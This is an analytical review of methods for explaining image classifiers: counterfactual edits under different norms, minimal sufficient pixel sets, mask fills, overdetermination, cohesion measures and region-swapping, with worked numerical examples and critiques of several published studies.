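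The usual formula for overlap divides the area that two regions share by the area they cover together, so a low overlap may simply mean that the change is small. If a bird occupies 8,000 pixels and an edit changes exactly the 400 pixels of its throat, the overlap is 400 / 8,000, or 0.05. That is the same as the average for l1, although a well-made edit to the throat might be an excellent explanation. A high overlap doesn't rule out changes to the background either. If an object fills 40% of a picture and the edit changes every pixel, the overlap is 0.40, slightly better than the average for l1.5. Taken together, the l1 result and the distance show that the changes were on the dog and covered very little of it.

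The gap between l1.5 and l2 is also much narrower in the average overlap than in the Samoyed example. The average difference, 0.38 against 0.35, isn't large, even though the pictures in which l2 repaints the background are striking.

Boreiko and colleagues also ran a user study with 18 machine-learning researchers and 94 images. Such a small group of specialists can't settle whether other people would learn more from one norm than from another.

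Images made with l1.5 and l2 helped Boreiko and colleagues find misleading features that the classifier had learnt, such as watermarks. They judged that the l1 images for the same classes had too many artefacts to be useful for this purpose. That is better evidence against l1 than the overlap score, because it concerns a practical use of the images.

### Was the comparison fair to l1?

The three searches did not have equivalent budgets, and no choice of numbers could have made them equivalent for every kind of change. For ImageNet pictures, Boreiko and colleagues allowed an l1 distance of 400, an l1.5 distance of 50 or an l2 distance of 12. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, has 150,528 colour values (three per pixel). If all the changed values change by the same amount, each budget allows this many of them to change:

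| Change to each value | l1 budget of 400 | l1.5 budget of 50 | l2 budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (black to white) | 400 | 353 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 1,000 | 576 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 11,180 | 14,400 |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 125,000 | all 150,528 |

The l1 budget lets the search alter more of the picture than the other budgets do when the changes are extreme, but less when they are moderate. Recolouring a dog's coat probably requires a moderate change to many pixels. At a change of 0.1 per value, the l1 search could alter less than 3% of the picture, and it would have needed a budget of 1,440 to alter as much as the l2 search could. Some of the contrast between the Samoyed pictures may therefore come from the size of the l1 budget rather than the norm.

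The probabilities in that example support this suspicion. The l1 image reached a probability of only 0.33 for "Pomeranian". That may still be the highest among the thousand classes, but an image with such a low probability is unlikely to show the new breed clearly.

The dung beetle is a better test. The classifier had labelled it a tiger beetle with a probability of 0.85. After the search, the probability of "dung beetle" was 0.88 with l1, 0.99 with l1.5 and 1.00 with l2. The l1 image was clearly valid, but it was still the original beetle with a few pixels in unnatural colours. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat that the classifier had labelled "truck", the l1 search raised the probability of "cat" to 0.90 and also left artefacts. At least in these two cases, a weak effect on the classifier doesn't explain the artefacts.

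Realism scores are also worst for l1, but they don't clearly favour either l1.5 or l2. Boreiko and colleagues computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better, on two robust versions of the same network. One was trained against l2 perturbations only, and the other received a few additional rounds of training against l1 and l∞ perturbations (l∞ is the size of the largest single change). The l1 images scored worst on both networks, with 27.6 and 22.6. The l1.5 images scored better than the l2 images on the network with the additional training (14.8 against 15.5), but worse on the original one (16.4 against 15.6).

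Boreiko and colleagues warn that a search can do very well on this score by barely altering its pictures, because an unaltered test photograph is already perfectly realistic. They therefore also started searches from pictures unlike the training data, where a search has to add features of the target class to score well. The figures above are averages of the two results.

A fairer experiment would give each norm the budget it needs to reach the same target probability, say 0.9, then compare where the changes fall and what they look like. I expect l1 would still do badly, given the beetle and cat examples, but less badly than the Samoyed example suggests.

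### A sparse 3 that still looks like a 5

The same problem had already appeared with handwritten digits. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) begins with a search that minimises the sum of several terms. One term falls as the classifier moves away from the original label. Two others, the l1 distance and the squared l2 distance from the original, favour small, sparse changes. The last measures the difference between a picture and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. This difference is a rough test of realism, because an autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds ordinary digits well and strange shapes badly.

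This search altered a picture of a 5 until the classifier labelled it 3. To a person the picture still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it was also closer to a 5. Van Looveren and Klaise call such results "sparse but uninterpretable". The realism term didn't prevent this result, because it only requires the picture to resemble some digit, and a slightly altered 5 still does.

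They solved this by adding a term for the target class. They compress the training pictures with the first half of the autoencoder, then make a prototype for each class by averaging the pictures closest to the original in this compressed form. The search then moves the picture towards the nearest prototype of a different class. Starting from the 5, it changed more pixels and produced a readable 6.

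This example doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, since the target class changed along with the search. Turning a 5 into a 6 mostly means closing a loop, which may be easier than making a 3. Van Looveren and Klaise also define "interpretable" as close to the training data, especially that of the target class, and measure it with autoencoders instead of asking people. Such a measure can fail, as Hvilshøj and colleagues later showed with the almost black picture that scored better than a recognisable 8.

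Their own example of house prices illustrates a harder problem with their definition. A model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms without enlarging the house raises the valuation above that amount. Van Looveren and Klaise consider this explanation hard to interpret, because houses in the higher price range usually have more floor space as well. But if the model responds to bedrooms alone, the sparse explanation is accurate, and adding floor space to the explanation would hide a fault in the model. The sparse 3 could be defended in the same way, since those few pixels did change the label.

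A person can understand "more bedrooms" and check whether the model treats other houses the same way. When the change is a handful of grey pixels on a 5, it isn't clear what to check in the next picture. A sparse change to an image may not correspond to any feature a person can name, while a sparse change to a table of data can, even if it is unrealistic.

Van Looveren and Klaise point out that a prototype can guide the search so well that the term for the classifier's output becomes unnecessary. The classifier is then needed only to label the sample of training pictures and to check whether the label has changed. This saves a lot of computing, because estimating the influence of every pixel in a digit otherwise takes 1,568 calls to the classifier at each step. But the shape of the resulting 6 then comes mostly from the autoencoder and the training pictures, so the viewer may learn more about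 what 6s look like than about what makes this classifier label a picture as a 6.

### What recent work changes in this account

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that an l1 budget usually doesn't force a search to use a few extreme pixels. They limited how much three adversarial attacks with l1 budgets could change any single colour value, and tested this in 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary (non-robust) network. In every combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success under a limit of 32/255 or less, about an eighth of the brightness range.

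The successful changes were much more spread out when they were limited. Shirian and colleagues measured this with the squared l1 distance divided by the squared l2 distance, which equals n if n values change by the same amount. For one attack on ImageNet pictures, they compared limited and unlimited changes with almost the same l1 distance. The median unlimited change was equivalent to 215 equally changed values, and the median limited change to about 1,770. The largest change to any single value fell from 0.46 to 0.016.

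They also tried running the attack without a limit and reducing the extreme values afterwards. For one attack on CIFAR-10, this succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about 92% when the attack worked within the limit from the start. The extreme pixels were essential to the change the search had found, but other changes could alter the label without them. Someone who removed those pixels and saw the old label return would have been wrong to conclude that the decision depended on them.

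Another of their results suggests that l1 searches can work badly. On one ImageNet network, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a limit and on 78.75% with a limit of 32/255. Every limited change was also allowed in the unlimited search, so the unlimited search missed some solutions. Boreiko's l1 images may have suffered from a similar weakness, which is another reason not to attribute all their faults to the norm.

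But spreading the change doesn't make it an explanation. These attacks were designed to produce any wrong label, and on ordinary networks they find adversarial examples. With the limit in place, a learned measure of visible difference fell by about 68% for one attack. A fainter pattern replaced the coloured dots, and a viewer would learn even less about the class from it.

The results were mixed for robust networks, which Boreiko and colleagues needed for their counterfactual images. A network trained against l1 attacks behaved much like the ordinary ones. On two networks trained against l∞ attacks, one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every limit that Shirian and colleagues tried. It remains open whether a limit on single pixels would remove the artefacts from l1 counterfactual images without making them invalid.

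Robust training also affects where changes fall, whatever the norm. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose that an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, and that gᵢ is the rate at which the network's loss rises with pixel i. The worst change moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so for small ε the loss rises by about

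ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|)

Training the network to withstand this change therefore penalises the l1 norm of the influences, which tends to push many of them close to zero and concentrate the remaining influence in fewer pixels. A search under l1.5, which distributes its budget according to the squares of the influences, then starts from a map that is already sparse. The changes on Boreiko's dung beetle were probably so well concentrated because of the classifier as well as the distance measure, and the same norm on an ordinary network could give much less concentrated changes.

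Other researchers apply sparsity to units larger than single pixels. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) group neighbouring pixels and colour channels, and penalise each group that the search changes. They argue that this makes adversarial examples easier to interpret and helps to identify which image features are robust. The changes are more orderly, but the attack succeeded on 100% of the pictures in its tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the attack can always find a few groups of pixels that change the label, finding them in a particular picture is weak evidence that they contain something characteristic of the new class.

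*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes adversarial perturbations as typically uninterpretable, and proposes changing individual semantic features inside the network instead of pixels. A sparse autoencoder finds these features by rewriting the network's internal activity as a combination of a few active units. People can try to name each unit by looking at the images that activate it most. Changing one unit is a sparse edit that a viewer can understand if the unit's name fits.

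## Does a minimal set of pixels that preserves the decision explain it?

A search can look for the fewest pixels to keep instead of the fewest to change. It hides the rest of the image and checks whether the classifier still gives the original label. Both kinds of search produce small masks that look alike, but the mask from this search marks pixels that are enough to preserve the decision, rather than pixels whose loss alters it.

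*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of region on ImageNet, using names that Dabkowski and Gal had introduced a year earlier. A smallest deletion region is the smallest set of pixels whose removal lowers the score of the original class. A smallest supporting region is the smallest set that keeps this score high when the rest of the image is replaced. The deletion regions contained more artefacts. Chang and colleagues suspect that deletion is too easy, because the original class becomes less likely whenever any of the other 999 classes becomes more likely, while keeping one particular class likely is harder to do by accident. Adversarial examples exploit the same freedom to raise any other class.

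### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler (2025) define these ideas exactly in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* builds on their definitions. The definitions apply to a given classifier, image and fill (whatever replaces the hidden pixels).

- A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original label when only these pixels are visible.
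- A set is necessary if the label changes when the fill replaces these pixels and the rest of the picture stays.
- A set is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary.

In each case the set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller set inside it has the same property. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest such set in the picture, because another minimal set elsewhere could have a tenth as many pixels.

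Removing one pixel at a time cannot prove that a set is minimal, because a label can disappear and return as pixels are added. ResNet50 recognised a ladybug both in a whole photograph and in a small part of it. When Kelly and Chockler uncovered a few more pixels (10 in one passage of their paper, 20 in another), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. So a set might lose the label when any single pixel is removed, yet contain a much smaller set that keeps it. Kelly and Chockler prove that finding minimal sets exactly is intractable in general, so practical tools approximate them.

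The tool ReX divides the picture into four parts, covers every combination of them and records which combinations preserve the label. Parts that often appear in successful combinations get more credit, and ReX divides them further. It repeats this process 20 times from different random divisions to rank all the pixels. Then it uncovers pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returns.

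The size of these sets depends heavily on whether they must preserve only the label or also its confidence. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The tiny sufficient set kept that label with a confidence of 0.04, still higher than for any other class. A complete set reached 0.757, higher than for the whole picture, and removing those pixels changed the label to "toilet seat". To reproduce the original 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to uncover 82% of the picture, including pixels that lowered the confidence. Across three networks and three datasets, the sets ReX found covered on average about 4% of the picture when preserving only the label and about 53% when also preserving the confidence. A sufficient set can therefore explain why "washbasin" ranked first, but not why its confidence was 0.6.

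### Turning the sets into medical counterfactual images

Hiding pixels can't show what a healthy scan would have to look like for a classifier to call it diseased. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* gets the missing content from other patients' images, without a generative model:

1. ReX first computes a sufficient or complete set for each training image that the classifier labels as diseased.
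2. For a new image labelled healthy, the method finds the closest diseased image by l2 distance. It lists the pixel values in that image's set, without duplicates and in order of size.
3. It places a small rectangle on the new image, at the centre of the diseased image's set. A clinician could choose another place.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier again. It takes larger steps until the label changes or the image is too far from the original, in which case it tries a larger rectangle.
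5. A last, optional step smooths the outline of the rectangle.

The researchers tested 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions. With complete sets, the method changed the label of 85% of the scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and of 67% of the lesions within 0.48. It outperformed a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model when the distance limit was low. With a higher limit, both generative methods succeeded on more skin pictures, but often by altering most of the image.

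The paper describes this as transferring causal evidence, which seems too strong because the method transfers only a list of brightness values and a location. ReX showed that certain pixels, in their original arrangement and with everything else hidden, were enough for the label "diseased". A rectangle of similar values in another patient's brain makes a different picture, which the classifier may relabel for a different reason. The final check proves only that the counterfactual image is valid. The paper accepts that the edit may not look like disease, because its aim is to expose faults in the classifier, and it leaves to future work whether clinicians find the images useful.

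### The overinterpretation experiments

The best-known evidence that sufficient sets can be unintelligible to people comes from *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* by Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020). They studied three networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs and removed pixels one by one. At each step, they tried masking each remaining pixel on its own, then permanently masked the one whose loss lowered the network's confidence least. The mask colour was the average over all pictures. The sufficient set was the last pixels left, only as many as the network needed to be 99% confident.

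On average, this took less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 pixels out of 1,024. ImageNet pictures are too large for this procedure, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to rank the pixels and masked many at a time. The Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the picture on average to reach 90% confidence. The pixels it needed for "pizza" were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

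Carter and colleagues also kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 test picture. One network classified 92.48% of these fragments correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full pictures. It did no better than chance with a random 5% of pixels. All three networks were slightly more confident about the selected fragments than about the full pictures.

Four people then classified 100 pictures, first with 5% of the pixels visible, then with 30% and 50%. With 5% visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% by chance and about 94% for people shown full CIFAR-10 pictures. Four participants are very few, but the difference is so large that adding more would hardly change the conclusion.

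Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network is confident although the visible pixels contain nothing a person would recognise as evidence. They argue that the fragments contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, because new networks trained only on such fragments classified about 92.5% of the test fragments correctly, compared with about 50% for networks trained on random fragments.

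A weakness of this retraining experiment is that the original network's predicted label guided the choice of pixels in each fragment, so their positions may reveal that label. A new network could learn to infer the label from these positions and would then be right about as often as the original. The comparison with random pixels doesn't rule this out, because their positions contain no such hint. The low accuracy of other networks on these fragments is also a reason for caution. One network classified 94.8% of its own fragments correctly, but a separately trained network with the same design classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

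### What newer networks need

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX on 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The following are some of their results, with accuracy measured on the 500 pictures that had known labels:

| Network | Average sufficient set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge (version 1) | 5.0% of the picture | 89.0% |
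| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 82.8% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 80.0% |

Newer networks also have small sufficient sets. EVA Giant, which has about a billion parameters, needs less of the picture than Inception does.

Whether a small set is a bad sign is less clear. Carter and colleagues assumed that a network with larger sets overinterprets less, and found that correctly classified images had larger sets than misclassified ones. Kelly and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction, and their most accurate networks had some of the smallest sets. They suggest that tiny sets may indicate overfitting, but also that such sets show how well a network copes with masked images.

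The size of the set also depends on the search method. For Inception V3, the sets averaged 9.1% of the picture in one study and 23.9% in the other, even though the smaller sets had to meet the stricter condition of 90% confidence. The pictures differed, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but a gap in this direction suggests that ReX's sets were far from the smallest possible. Kelly and Chockler also found that the size varied with the tool used to rank the pixels. Rankings from LIME, which estimates the importance of whole regions, led to sufficient sets of about 14% of the picture, compared with 4% for ReX's own ranking.

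The networks' sets also differ in location. Kelly and colleagues compared the sets from the best network of each design, using pictures that all of these networks had classified correctly. The average overlap between two networks' sets was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. A sufficient set is evidence about one network's response to one picture, and it can't show which part of the picture identifies the object in general.

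### Why a faithful set can be unreadable

Anyone with the classifier can check that a set of pixels is sufficient by hiding all the others with the same fill and seeing whether the label changes. In this sense, a sufficient set is faithful even if it looks like noise. Carter and colleagues warn that a method that favours explanations people like may hide a fault in the classifier. If a network does respond to scattered pixels, a tidy outline of the animal would mislead users about how the network works.

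Much of what makes a picture readable to a person is redundant for a classifier. A person recognises a bill by its whole outline, but if 20 scattered pixels of the bill are enough to preserve the label, a minimal set must leave out the rest. The classifier also has an easier task than someone who wants to know what is in the picture, because it only has to rank the classes on a fixed list. A patch of blue may be enough to put "ship" ahead of "horse". Kelly and Chockler explicitly don't claim that their sets are easier to interpret than other explanations.

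Sufficiency also does not imply that the network used only these pixels when it classified the original picture. Many other pixels in the washbasin photograph raised or lowered the confidence. The fragment shows what the network does with an almost entirely hidden picture, which the network's owner will probably never give it.

### When the fill or the mask's outline decides

Hiding pixels means replacing them with something, and a photograph that is 95% grey is unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks, the older of the two main designs, often respond to the pattern of the mask instead of the visible pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example with a photograph of a flatworm. Whichever parts were missing, a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, gave a wrong label such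 as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The blank squares formed a grid, so the image did resemble a crossword. A vision transformer, the newer design, kept the original label or chose one that suited what was still visible.

Medical images have the same problem. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant parts of a scan shifted the classifier's prediction towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

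Such a bias can make a sufficient set too large. If the blank squares favour "crossword puzzle", for example, the search has to uncover extra pixels of the flatworm to overcome them. The set becomes too small when the fill favours the original label, and Kelly and Chockler point out that it is empty when a completely hidden picture already gets that label. For instance, if a classifier labels a blank scan healthy, the sufficient set for a real scan that it labels healthy contains no pixels.

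Kelly and colleagues hide pixels by setting them to zero, and acknowledge that this makes nearly every masked picture unlike the training data. They argue that the networks still classify the pictures sensibly, and that the pixel sets ReX finds almost always lie inside or overlap the object outlines drawn by people. But a set can overlap an outline and still be mostly background, and Carter and colleagues found that the pixels they selected from ImageNet pictures were concentrated outside the objects.

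Chang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by filling hidden pixels with plausible content. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of being hidden and draws many masks from these probabilities. For each mask, a generative model paints the hidden part to match its surroundings, and the classifier scores the result. FIDO then adjusts the probabilities to keep the score high with as few original pixels as possible. They tested six ways of filling the hidden pixels on 1,971 ImageNet pictures. The share of marked pixels outside the box around the object was smallest with the strongest generative model.

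The masks were compact partly because Chang and colleagues searched on a coarse grid and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. More seriously, the generative model fills in the removed pixels based on those that remain. If these include a goose's head, the model may paint a plausible body, so the classifier receives more of the goose than the mask marks. The mask would then show what is sufficient for the classifier and the generative model together. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) also argues that generative fills over-regularise the explanation, and replaces them with knockoffs, artificial values that imitate the statistical relations between the real ones.

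In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) fill the hidden part without a second model, by mixing two altered copies of the same picture, one blurred and one strongly distorted. The blurred copy preserves the rough layout, while the distorted copy makes it harder for the search to rely on colours that survive blurring. During the search they also shift, rotate and recolour the combined picture, so that the mask can't depend on one exact arrangement. They rightly claim only that the pixels they select are sufficient within this mixture. Like Kelly and colleagues, they found that different network designs often relied on different regions.

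A more direct check is to use several fills. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter sufficient set, which must preserve the label under every fill on a given list. The list could include a flat colour, a blur and an unrelated photograph. A set that preserves the label only when the other pixels are one shade of grey would probably fail this test. Their experiments use only zeros as the fill, so they don't show how much larger the sets would have to be to pass.

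A network can also be trained to cope with missing pixels. Carter and colleagues blanked a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. One network's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on corrupted ones, and the sufficient sets became larger. As with adversarial training, the explanation then applies to the new network rather than the original.

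### Two regions that each suffice

Even with an ideal fill, a minimal sufficient set can omit most of what supports a decision. Suppose a 200-by-200-pixel photograph shows a brambling on a branch. Its bill covers 100 pixels and its orange breast covers 900. The classifier answers "brambling" whenever it can see either the whole bill or the whole breast, and a part of either isn't enough:

| Visible | Label |
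|---|---|
| Bill, breast and branch | brambling |
| Breast and branch | brambling |
| Bill and branch | brambling |
| Bill only | brambling |
| Breast only | brambling |
| Branch only | another bird |

The bill is a minimal sufficient set, and so is the breast. A search for the fewest pixels would report only the bill, which is 0.25% of the picture. Hiding the bill wouldn't change the label, because the breast would still be visible, but someone who saw only this mask might conclude that the classifier recognises bramblings by their bills and expect the label to change. Changing the label requires hiding at least one pixel in each region, because part of a region isn't sufficient. The smallest complete set has 101 pixels: the whole bill, which makes the set sufficient, and one pixel of the breast, so that hiding the set changes the label.

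If the classifier instead needs to see both regions, the only minimal sufficient set is the bill and breast together, 1,000 pixels, but hiding a single pixel of either changes the label. So a viewer can't infer from the size of the smallest mask that preserves the decision how small a deletion would change it, or infer the first from the second. The viewer needs to see both masks to tell whether either region is enough on its own or the classifier needs both.

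Neither mask shows where a counterfactual edit has to go. With the first classifier, covering the brambling's bill with a grey patch doesn't change the label. Replacing the bill with a long, thin one might still change the label to "hummingbird", because the new bill is evidence for another class, while the patch isn't evidence for any particular class.

Real pictures often have several sufficient sets. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) argue in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* that reporting only one severely limits what people can learn about the classifier, and they present a tool that finds more. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches groups of similar neighbouring pixels for as many sufficient sets as it can find. It accepts a set if the classifier's score remains at least 90% of the original when the rest of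 the picture is blurred.

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when two or more sufficient causes of it occur, as when two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, look for this in classifiers with a method called CLEAR Image (not the CLEAR of 2026). They applied it to chest X-rays that a classifier had labelled "pleural effusion", which means fluid around the lungs. A generative network makes a healthy version of the X-ray, and CLEAR Image divides both versions into matching segments. It replaces up to four segments at a time with healthy ones, records the classifier's probability of effusion, and fits an equation to the results:

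probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

Here w is a constant plus the weight of each segment that still comes from the original X-ray. In one example, the constant was −4.9, so the probability with only healthy segments was below 1%. Segment 9 had a weight of 11.7, so restoring it alone gave w = 6.8 and a probability of about 99.9%. Restoring segment 11 alone also brought the probability above 99%, so the label was overdetermined. White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17% of the X-rays.

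A method that adds up the contributions of the segments, as LIME does, can't represent a case where two segments each contribute at least 0.99 to the probability. Their sum would be at least 1.98, and a probability can't exceed 1.

Overdetermination also affects counterfactual images. In another X-ray, replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone with its healthy version left the probability unchanged, but replacing both reduced it to 0.43 and changed the label. Replacing one segment was enough to change the label in only 17% of the X-rays, while 78% needed two to four.

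The healthy version is a better fill than grey here because it makes the question specific, namely why the classifier chose effusion rather than healthy. But the sufficient segments are derived from the equation, which was fitted to X-rays with at most four segments replaced. The claim about segment 9 concerns an X-ray with every other segment replaced, far outside that range. White and colleagues check the equation's accuracy on the edits that change the label, not on these nearly healthy X-rays. Running the classifier on a healthy X-ray with only segment 9 restored would test the claim directly.

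## Do connected-component and cohesion measures show what has changed?

Mask size and pixel distances ignore where the changed pixels are, so detecting a scattered change requires a different kind of score. Cohesion measures score how closely the marked pixels hold together in space. One such measure is the number of connected components, which are groups of marked pixels in which each pixel can be reached from every other through neighbouring marked pixels.

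### Five measures and three masks

These are five common choices:

- The component count is the number of connected components. It depends on whether two pixels that touch only at a corner count as neighbours.
- The share of the largest component is the number of pixels in it, divided by the number of marked pixels.
- The boundary length is the number of places where a marked and an unmarked pixel share a side. For a graded mask, the equivalent is the total variation, which adds up |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all pairs of pixels i and j that share a side.
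- The bounding-box area is the area of the smallest upright rectangle that contains every marked pixel.
- The mean distance is the average straight-line distance between two marked pixels, taken over all pairs.

Suppose three masks each mark 16 pixels, or 4%, of a 20 by 20 image. The first is a solid 4 by 4 block. The second is four rows of four isolated pixels, with five steps from each pixel to the next. The third is a diagonal line. None of them touches the edge of the image.

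| Measure | Block | Isolated pixels | Diagonal line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, if only shared sides count | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Components, if corners count too | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Share of the largest component | 100% | 6.25% | 6.25% or 100% |
| Boundary length | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| Bounding-box area | 16 pixels | 256 pixels | 256 pixels |
| Mean distance | 2.14 | 10.71 | 8.01 |

All five measures separate the block from the isolated pixels, but they give conflicting results for the line. The line is one component, like the block, if pixels that touch only at corners count as connected, and 16 components, like the isolated pixels, if they don't. Its boundary length and bounding box also match those of the isolated pixels, although anyone would see a line in one mask and dots in the other.

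Rotating the line to horizontal changes most of these numbers. It becomes one component under either rule, its boundary length falls from 64 to 34, and its bounding box shrinks from 256 pixels to 16. An edit that darkens the edge of a feather would therefore be measured as cohesive or scattered depending on the angle of the bird's wing.

Boundary length and mean distance also grow with the size of the mask. A solid block of 8 by 8 pixels has a boundary of 32 and a mean distance of about 4.2, roughly twice the values for the equally solid smaller block. These measures are therefore comparable only between masks of similar size, or after a correction for size.

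Dabkowski and Gal used the bounding box in a saliency metric that they proposed in 2017 for masks that preserve a decision. They crop the picture to the box, enlarge the crop, run the classifier on it and compute

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the box's share of the picture and p is the probability of the original class. Lower scores are better. If p is 0.9 for both masks, the block scores −2.89 and the diagonal line −0.34. The crop contains everything inside the box, so for the line the classifier sees 256 pixels, of which the mask marks only 16. A good score shows that a small rectangle was enough for the classifier, not that the marked pixels were.

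Some methods favour cohesive masks during the search. Chang and colleagues, for example, in effect penalised total variation. A compact mask from such a search is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on one compact region.

### What a good cohesion score can hide

No published study appears to have scored the masks of counterfactual images by component count or another cohesion measure and compared the scores with people's judgements. The failures described here follow from the definitions and from constructed examples, and it is unknown how often they occur with real counterfactual images.

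Every measure depends on the threshold that turns the difference map into a mask. Raising the threshold can lower the component count by removing a component, or raise it by splitting one in two. Suppose three pixels in a row changed by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. They form one component at a threshold of 0.05, two at 0.2, and one again at 0.35. A count of 1 also doesn't show whether the mask is localised. In the bird photograph where a generator shifted every pixel by about 0.01 and changed the throat more strongly, a threshold of zero gives one component that fills the picture, while a threshold of 0.05 gives one component on the throat.

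Stray pixels affect some measures far more than others. Suppose the 4 by 4 block lies near the top left corner of the image, and one pixel near the bottom right also passes the threshold. The component count doubles, the mean distance rises from 2.14 to about 4.1, and the bounding box grows from 16 pixels to 256. The share of the largest component falls only from 100% to 94%, so it is the safest of the five when the difference map is noisy. Deleting all components below some minimum size would remove the stray pixel, but also any small change that decided the label, such as a distant traffic light turning from red to green.

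A single changed pixel scores extremely well on all of these measures. It forms one component that contains 100% of the marked pixels, its bounding box is as small as possible, and there are no other marked pixels that could be far away. The uninformative one-pixel attacks by Su and colleagues would therefore count as perfectly cohesive.

One component can also cover several meaningful parts. The bill, crown and throat of a bird touch each other, so an edit that recolours all three changes one connected region. A viewer would list three changes and couldn't tell which of them were needed to change the label.

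The reverse happens when a single meaningful change falls in separate places. Suppose an edit turns both eyes in a portrait from brown to blue, and each eye is 4 pixels wide and 2 high, with a gap of 4 pixels between them. The mask has 16 pixels, like the earlier ones, but it has two components, a largest share of 50%, a boundary of 24 and a bounding box of 24 pixels. A meaningless 4 by 4 smudge on the cheek would score better on all four measures. Objects in front of the subject cause the same problem. If a twig crosses a bird's breast, recolouring the breast changes two separate regions.

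A uniform tint gets some of the best scores. If an edit makes every pixel slightly yellower and the threshold is low enough to mark them all, the mask is one component with a share of 100%. Its boundary length is zero because no marked pixel has an unmarked neighbour. Only the bounding box, which fills the picture, and the mean distance of about 10.4 show that the change isn't local.

Finally, entirely different changes can produce identical masks. The same region over a bird's bill could mark a change from black to yellow, a new pattern of stripes, or a different shape, and all five measures would be the same for each. Changes of shape are especially hard to read from a mask. When an edit shortens a bill, most of the marked pixels are where the tip used to be, and they show sky in the counterfactual image. Whether the change counts as "on the bird" then depends on which image the outline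 comes from.

### Swapping regions between two photographs

Scoring a change by the part it falls on requires pictures in which people have already marked the parts. CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, has a point, or keypoint, for each of 15 parts, such as the beak, the crown and the left wing. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used these annotations to check a method that copies regions from one photograph into another:

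1. Choose a second photograph, called the distractor, that the classifier already assigns to the target class.
2. Run both photographs through the earlier layers of the network. For the bird pictures, this gives each one a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 512 numbers describing the content of each cell.
3. Replace one cell of the original with one cell of the distractor, run the remaining layers, and record the probability of the target class. Try all 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations and keep the best.
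4. Repeat with the remaining cells until the label changes.

If fᵢ is the content of cell i in the original and f′ is the distractor's grid, the new content of the cell is

(1 − aᵢ) · fᵢ + aᵢ · f′_π(i)

where aᵢ is 1 for a replaced cell and 0 otherwise, and π(i) is the distractor cell that the method copies to position i. "Minimal" here means that as few aᵢ as possible equal 1. Finding the true minimum is expensive, since there are already about 2.8 million ways to make two swaps. Taking the best single swap each time is much faster, but it may need more swaps than necessary. On average, the label changed after 7.4 swaps when the target class was random and after 5.3 when it was a similar-looking species.

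The classifier gives the new label to the altered grid. Goyal and colleagues also paste the regions together into a composite image, but only as an illustration, and the classifier might not give that image the new label. The method therefore doesn't produce a counterfactual image in the strict sense.

A cell's location is also less exact than it looks on the grid. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. But according to the supplement to a later study by Vandenhende and colleagues, a cell in this type of network (VGG-16) can respond to an area of 212 by 212 pixels, almost 90% of the picture. Pixels near the centre of that area usually have more influence, so the cell's position is still informative, but copying the cell on a bird's bill may also copy information about the rest of the bird.

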